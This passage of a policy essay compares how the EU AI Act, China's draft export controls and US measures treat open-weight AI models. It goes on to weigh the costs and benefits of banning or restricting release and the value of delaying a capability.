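The EU's AI Act gives developers of open models lighter duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". The developer of a general-purpose model must normally prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. A developer who publishes the weights under a free and open license is exempt, but must still publish a summary of the training data and respect copyright. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must prepare the documentation even if the model is open, and must also test the model, reduce the risks found, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

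The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations. A common estimate of that number is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

where the parameters are those the model uses for each token. A model that uses 50 billion parameters and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations and stays below the line. With 35 trillion tokens it needs 1.05 × 10^25 and crosses it. Nobody thinks that the extra text makes the difference between a safe model and a dangerous one. The number is a cheap first filter that developers can calculate in advance, and the European Commission can also designate a model below it. It has the same weakness as the size threshold in President Biden's 2023 order.

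Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. This power is effective for closed models, but for open models it can stop only further distribution where the law applies.

#### China

China has come closest to regulating the release of weights directly. On October 16, 2026, its ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to their list of banned and restricted exports, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026). The proposal would ban the export of 14 and require a license for the other 26. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive state data, and AI agents that serve defense, government or critical infrastructure. A researcher quoted there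 says the draft prohibits "core" large models and restricts "important" ones. A developer could not tell which models fit either term without asking an official.

China's draft covers running a restricted model on servers abroad, but not letting foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that exports of open-source technology would get simplified licenses, and that anything already public would be exempt. The American letter of June 12 did nearly the reverse by controlling remote use. China's approach makes more sense as a safety measure, because nobody can undo the transfer of a model abroad. The commerce ministry cited AI that can write and modify malicious software by itself, but safety is only part of the draft's purpose, since it also covers solar cells.

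The draft has not stopped open releases so far. Within a week, an account linked to state television announced that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The account wrote that companies could continue their commercial efforts "as usual", according to Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026). Public comment closed on November 15, and Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro the same month. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the draft as a demonstration that Beijing could cut off the supply of open models if it wanted to.

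| Rule | Trigger | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| US rule of January 2025 (rescinded) | Export of weights trained with over 10^26 operations | Exempt |
| US letter of June 2026 (lifted) | Any foreign person's access to two named models | Does not arise |
| US order of June 2026 | Classified tests of hacking skill; voluntary | Reportedly exempt |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model; stricter duties above 10^25 operations | Lighter duties, unless the model poses systemic risk |
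| China's draft of October 2026 | Transfer abroad of listed technology | Simplified license; exempt once public |

None of these rules depends on whether a model is dual-use, since every general-purpose model is. The best trigger would be how much more harm an attacker could do with a modified version of the model than with what people can already download. No government has written that into a rule, and current tests may not be good enough to support one. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) warns that without reliable measurements some judgments will be wrong, and that an open model approved by mistake spreads worldwide. The developer of a closed model can still withdraw it and fix it.

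Export law is also hard to apply to what models produce. Just Security observes that frontier models can probably write out export-controlled technical information, but the rules are written for cases where one known party gives another a fixed document. Controls can also obstruct people who work on defenses. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that rules meant to prevent biological weapons may be increasing the risk of them. For instance, a company testing whether its model reveals controlled biological information may need a license before a foreign virologist on its own staff can read the answers.

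### Who could a ban stop?

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Any ban has to bind the developer that publishes the weights, the website that hosts them, the company that rents out computers to run them, or the person who downloads them.

#### Developers

The developer is the best target for limits on release, because it may hold the only copies until publication. Khawam likewise concludes that export controls can work "only at the right chokepoints". But a government can give orders only to developers within its reach, so Washington cannot order Moonshot, a Chinese company, to withhold its weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, and he infers that it did not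 consider Moonshot's Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

Washington can punish Moonshot, the company behind K3. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table" after the White House accused Moonshot of training on the output of American models, a complaint about copying rather than danger. The Entity List restricts what American firms may sell to a foreign company. Adding Moonshot would make its next model harder to build, but it would not remove existing copies of K3. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, opposes an outright ban on foreign open models because American companies benefit from them, as Hugging Face did in July.

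Banning only American open models might be worse than having no ban. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would not slow China and would push the rest of the world toward Chinese models. This is a fair objection to a blanket ban, but a weaker objection to withholding one unusually dangerous model, unless a Chinese equivalent is already available.

Developers can also lose weights they meant to keep private. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the files for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating. A rule that forbids publication therefore needs accompanying security rules, which the EU, at least, requires for the models it considers riskiest. Even good security does not prevent distillation, which requires only a model's answers. People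 disagree about how much distillation contributes to the performance of other models. Uren reports that Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, did not think it could account for Kimi K3's performance.

#### Hosts, clouds and users

Once weights are public, a ban may bind only people who obey the law, as Amodei argued about Chinese models. MacCarthy compares this argument to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, and replies that gun bans have still improved public safety. He adds that attackers would need a platform such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud company such as Amazon to run them, and that both are subject to American law.

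He is partly right, because the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, as Webster notes, and few criminals own that much. Most would have to rent it, and a cloud company could refuse or report them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which argues for abandoning export controls that don't work, agrees that the firms providing access to models are often well placed to act. But this control doesn't work at all for smaller models such as Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only one high-end processor. People can also share model files without Hugging Face, as Mistral did when it released a model through BitTorrent. MacCarthy accepts that facilities outside American jurisdiction are the real gap.

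Whether a ban that people can partly evade is worth having depends on how bad the worst case is. The two hypothetical technologies described earlier each save 999 lives a year if released openly. Misuse of the bounded one kills 100 people a year, and misuse of the catastrophic one kills an expected 10,000 a year. Suppose a ban stops 95% of the good use but only half of the misuse.

| | Lives lost because good use stops | Deaths prevented | Net effect per year |
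|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded technology | 949 | 50 | 899 more deaths |
| Catastrophic technology | 949 | 5,000 | 4,051 fewer deaths |

For the catastrophic technology, the ban does more good than harm if it stops as little as a tenth of the misuse. "Only outlaws will have it" is therefore a strong objection to banning ordinary tools but a weak one to banning tools that could kill millions. The calculation somewhat overstates the ban's benefit because it treats all misusers alike. A ban probably deters the casual ones, and someone set on starting a pandemic would go to more trouble than someone who wants to deface a website.

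An export control would be an odd way to impose such a ban. Just Security points out that developers would have to check every user's identity, which would end open access for everyone, and that the control would still do little about domestic misuse.

American courts might also object to limits on release. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. The Supreme Court's rulings on film censorship suggest three: a quick decision, a burden of proof on the censor, and prompt review by a judge. These protections seem wise even if the courts decide that weights are not speech, because they would also limit the abuses by regulators that Evans and colleagues fear.

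### Options for a model judged too risky

Several proposals stop short of a general ban. The most developed would make access to the American market depend on passing safety tests. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* would test every model for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, regardless of its origin or whether its weights were open. MacCarthy favors the same condition, partly because it would give China a reason to cooperate. A Chinese company would have to pass the tests to sell to American customers, so the rule could influence foreign developers without legal authority over them. It would not influence companies that don't care about those customers, and a company could still publish a model that failed. The tests would also have to cover versions modified to stop refusing harmful requests.

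A narrower option is to restrict only the riskiest models. NTIA observed in 2024 that limits on specific models trained on biological data might make biological weapons harder to develop. Such models have fewer users than general ones, so a mistaken restriction would do less harm. The tiers in *Beyond the Binary* would also restrict only the riskiest models.

Governments can also punish misuse instead of restricting releases. The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This may be enough for fraud and ordinary hacking, but it won't deter an attacker who expects to die, and it is inadequate when the harm is so large that no punishment matters.

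For models near the line, testing before release and restricted access seem better than a ban after publication. Both depend on acting while the developer still has the only copies, and for Chinese models that means either persuading Beijing or offering Chinese companies something they want. The two governments have channels for this. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a way to report incidents to each other, according to AsiaOne. MacCarthy thinks cooperation can last if it stays narrow and technical, and notes that the two countries' police already work together against online scam centers.

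### What a delay is worth

Supporters of imperfect limits can accept most of these objections and still argue that limits cause useful delay, but this is disputed. AsiaOne's report credits American chip controls with helping to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, though Chinese companies are finding ways around them. An essay in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that denying access keeps the United States ahead. These claims could both be true if the controls produced a lead of months that had to be regained with each new model.

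The value of such a lead depends on how long the defense takes. Suppose a published capability adds a 1% chance of disaster each year until a defense is ready, and a limit on release delays publication by five months. If defenders need ten months to patch the affected software, the delay halves the time they spend exposed. If they need five years to develop and distribute a vaccine, the delay cuts the total risk only from about 4.9% to 4.5%.

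Both figures hold only if defenders start work at once. If they wait until the capability is public, the delay postpones the danger without reducing it. To make use of the delay, the June order gives the government early access and sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws. But thirty days is short, given how slowly open-source maintainers have patched the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

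A limit on release delays the spread of a capability only until another developer publishes it. The delay would last much longer if all the leading developers were under the same rule, so an agreement between the United States and China would probably do more than a stricter rule in either country. If a limit also keeps the capability from the people who build defenses, they lose some of the benefit of the delay.
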